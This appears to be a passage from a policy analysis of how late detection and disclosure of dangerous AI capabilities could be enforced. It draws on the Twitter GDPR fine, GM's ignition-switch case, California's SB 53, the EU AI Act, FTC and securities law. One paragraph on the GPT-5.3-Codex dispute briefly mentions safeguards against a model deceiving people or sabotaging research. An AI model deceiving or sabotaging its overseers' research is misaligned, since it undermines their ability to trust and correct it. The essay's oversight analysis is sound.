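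The written evidence consisted mainly of tickets, a calendar invitation and a Slack message in which the officer asked to see the incident materials. None recorded the conversation in which the officer first heard about the breach. The Commission's own investigator had concluded that the records were not enough to determine whether Twitter had complied. Under constructive knowledge, the date that counted was January 3, so it no longer mattered exactly when the officer had heard.

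The incomplete records were a second violation. Twitter's main incident report didn't explain why the news had taken so long to reach the Irish company, and the Commission held that Twitter couldn't fix this by answering questions later. Twitter also changed its explanation during the inquiry. It first said the contractor's delay in assessing the bug departed from the agreed process, then said the contractor had met its obligations.

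The Data Protection Commission fined Twitter $500,000, or about €450,000, for both violations, according to its *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020). A board of European regulators had ordered the Commission to increase the fine it first proposed. Competition Policy International's *EU Fines Twitter $550K For GDPR Violations* reports that Twitter publicly blamed staffing between Christmas and New Year. The Commission had already rejected that excuse because Twitter's service keeps running on holidays.

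Even so, the Commission started counting from the day lawyers had assessed the problem and recognized it as a possible breach, rather than from December 29, when the ticket arrived. In the hypothetical developer's case, similar reasoning would point more clearly to March 23 than to March 16.

The decision would be more useful for tests run by contractors. Under the state AI laws, an outside lab that is slow to report an incident could delay the developer's deadline. Under the Irish reasoning, the lab's delay would count against the developer. American securities law is more lenient, since companies don't have to ask service providers for information outside their regular channels of communication, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*.

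### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which could turn off the engine and disable the front airbags. GM told the US car-safety regulator about the link to the airbags in February 2014, although a carmaker has only five working days to report a safety defect.

Those five days start when the carmaker determines that a defect is related to safety, much as Anthropic's 30 days start when it makes its own determination. But in an earlier case against GM, a federal court held in 1983 that a carmaker's duty to act arises when it determined *or should have determined* that a safety defect existed. Courts have no obvious reason to read Anthropic's clause the same way, because the clause is a voluntary policy and the carmakers' duty is in a statute. If they did, Anthropic couldn't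 extend its deadline by not deciding.

GM's committee records alone would have suggested a fairly short delay. One committee agreed in December 2013 to recommend a recall, and an executive committee met on December 17 but didn't agree to report the defect until January 31. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), the regulator's acting head, described much earlier evidence. A supplier had told GM in 2009, with a diagram, that the airbags wouldn't work unless the key was in the "run" position. In September 2012, a GM engineer explained in an email that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and the airbags would then fail to deploy. Testimony in a lawsuit that year contained similar information.

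Prosecutors chose spring 2012 as the date when GM knew its ignition switch had a safety defect, about 20 months before it reported the problem. By then, staff investigating airbag failures had identified the switch as a cause, and some supervisors and lawyers also knew, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015). Engineers had known since before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily, and drivers were reporting sudden stalls by 2004, but at that stage GM had decided that stalling wasn't a safety problem. The date therefore depended on when staff understood the consequences of the defect. An AI developer might similarly see a high hacking score weeks before realizing that it meets a threshold.

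GM staff had kept the airbag inquiry "offline," outside the normal recall process, so an auditor who checked only that process could have missed it. GM's training materials also discouraged words such as "defect" and "dangerous." The engineer's email still showed what the company knew because it described exactly what would happen in a crash. An investigator at an AI company would also need to search for descriptions of what a model did, since staff may have avoided the word "threshold."

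The regulator imposed a civil penalty of $35 million, then the legal maximum. In the criminal case, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer the charges for three years and then seek to dismiss them. The charges alleged that GM had concealed the defect from the regulator and defrauded consumers by assuring them that the cars were safe. The false assurances seem to have cost GM far more than the missed deadline did. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, while Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 linked to the switch. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

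GM also helped the government a lot by running its own investigation and handing over documents that attorney-client privilege would have protected. An AI developer could withhold such documents, so if its lawyers had discussed whether a model met a threshold, investigators might not be able to get the most revealing messages.

### California's law and the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that holds developers to their own promises. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with those frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

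The first public test of these duties came about five weeks after they took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. It argued that the High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently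 for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

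The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since. Without access to OpenAI's internal records, it is hard to say who was right. The allegation seems reasonable given the framework's wording, but OpenAI may have always held the narrower reading it published in the system card released with the model. Minutes from the Safety Advisory Group's meetings before the release could show whether OpenAI already held that reading or adopted it because a safeguard was missing.

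SB 53 would have let OpenAI avoid the dispute by changing its framework before the release. A developer must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days of making it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a voluntary plan, which it can change as needed, and be honest about it. A developer could therefore raise its threshold after a worrying test and before the committee reached a decision, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about the change.

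A company can also decide how much of its policy the law covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaching the 30-day clause in that policy may therefore not violate SB 53, unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

The ban on false statements may be more useful for checking dates. If the hypothetical developer announced that it had first seen evidence on April 13, the access log from March 23 would contradict that claim. The statement could be illegal even if no deadline applied, provided the difference was material and the company couldn't show that it had made an honest mistake.

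California's attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena such a log. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own practices while letting government check their claims. But SB 53 doesn't clearly require a developer to keep the log, so it could be deleted before anyone requests it. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation.

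### European fines, consumer law and investors

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The European Commission can fine a developer for breaching the act's duties or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A developer that gave a false detection date in such an answer could therefore be fined even if it had no duty to report the capability. The main uncertainty is whether the act covers a model that the developer uses only internally.

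In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, which Merken and Scarcella point out could include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC can demand documents before it sues, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It would also have to show that the claim was likely to matter to consumers, which is easier for a claim that a chatbot is safe than for a claim about the date of an internal committee meeting.

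In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data and then applied a looser policy to data it had already collected. A similar argument might work against an AI developer that applied a new threshold to customers who had relied on the old one. The argument would be much weaker if the developer announced the change in advance and applied it only to later models.

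Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company knew about it. If they paid $100 a share and sold at $80 after learning that the company had concealed an important test result, they could claim up to $20 a share, minus any part of the loss that the company proved had another cause. For 100 million shares, the claims could total $2 billion.

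Courts judge the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic's November amendments, which added and then updated its statement about the automated-research threshold, would make it hard to sue over an earlier draft. Much of what a company says about thresholds is also opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false because it turns out to be wrong, though it can be misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An investor might therefore have a better case over an omitted test result than over a company's view that a threshold was still some way off.

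Investors also have to wait for records, because a federal court normally pauses the exchange of evidence in these cases until it has decided whether to dismiss the claim. The company must preserve relevant documents in the meantime, but that doesn't help if it deleted its logs before anyone expected a lawsuit.

| Route | Is the duty binding? | Can the enforcer compel records? | Must the company keep them? | Can the company avoid a breach by changing its policy first? |
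|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: following the framework | Yes, for whatever the framework promises | Yes | No clear duty to keep test and access logs | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| SB 53: no false statements | Yes | Yes | Same | No, if the statement was false |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for covered models | Yes | Yes, for required documentation; access logs are less clear | Not for duties in the act itself |
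| FTC | Yes, for claims that matter to consumers | Yes | No general duty before an investigation | Usually, for future models |
| Investor lawsuit | Yes, for material statements | Yes, usually after the court refuses to dismiss | Once it expects a lawsuit | No, if the registration statement was false |

Policy changes protect a company most where the law enforces only the company's own promises, and much less where someone can show that the company made a false statement.

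### Which rules would work for capability tests

The consumer-product rule on employees would work well for AI companies. A researcher who runs dangerous-capability tests can presumably recognize a worrying score, so the company's time to evaluate the score could start when that researcher sees it. The company would also be responsible for results it should have read. An automatic alert for scores above the trigger would make the rule fairly easy to follow.

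The developer would still need time to check the result, and the nuclear rule offers a sensible way to limit that time. By the end of a fixed period, the developer would have to finish its evaluation or report why it couldn't. Sixty days is too long for a fast-moving AI company, but ten working days may be too short to carefully test a model near a threshold. Allowing an interim report makes a shorter period more realistic. The period should start when somebody sees the evidence, whether or not they write it down, to avoid the weakness in the nuclear definition.

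A deadline to evaluate might have changed the argument over Claude Mythos Preview less than critics expect. If Anthropic had been given ten working days after its review ended on February 24, it would have had to decide by March 10. A 30-day deadline starting on March 10 would have expired on April 9, two days after Anthropic published its analysis. Anthropic could still have been late if the earlier signs during training were strong enough to start the ten-day period sooner. But a definite deadline would have given critics something to test and Anthropic a much clearer defense.

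Consumer-product law also addresses changing standards. When an industry revises a voluntary safety standard on which the Consumer Product Safety Commission relies, the Commission decides whether to adopt the new version. Until it decides, a company need not report a product for failing the standard if the product meets either version. A stricter approach would be better for AI, because a single company can rewrite its own threshold. A regulator could judge each result against the policy in force when staff first saw it, unless an independent body had approved the change. The company could still improve its policy without changing the rules for evidence it already had.

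Constructive knowledge is harder to apply when experts disagree about what the evidence means. It suits an unread file with a clear score much better than a judgment about the pace of research. GM's switch failed GM's own specification, and Twitter's lawyers recognized a possible breach on a particular day. But most relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed its research threshold by July 2026, so it would be difficult to hold that any careful company in its position must have known it had.

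There is also no settled standard for a careful capability test. If somebody discovers a better prompt in June, a regulator shouldn't assume that the developer ought to have found it in March. The regulator could ask whether the developer used methods that competent testers were using in March, but those methods change quickly and the best ones may be confidential.

Investigators of an AI developer would also have fewer outside records. An outsider reported Twitter's bug. In GM's case, suppliers, crash victims and opponents in court all had evidence. A capability test may leave no record outside the developer, particularly if the model is never released. A duty to keep test results, access logs and staff messages for several years would therefore matter more for AI than it does for cars.

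Stronger liability could make staff less willing to write things down. GM trained employees to describe problems in less incriminating words, and an AI developer might move discussions of test results to phone calls. Automatic logs would limit the loss of evidence because they don't depend on what staff choose to write. A regulator could also reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own late detection and provides the original records.
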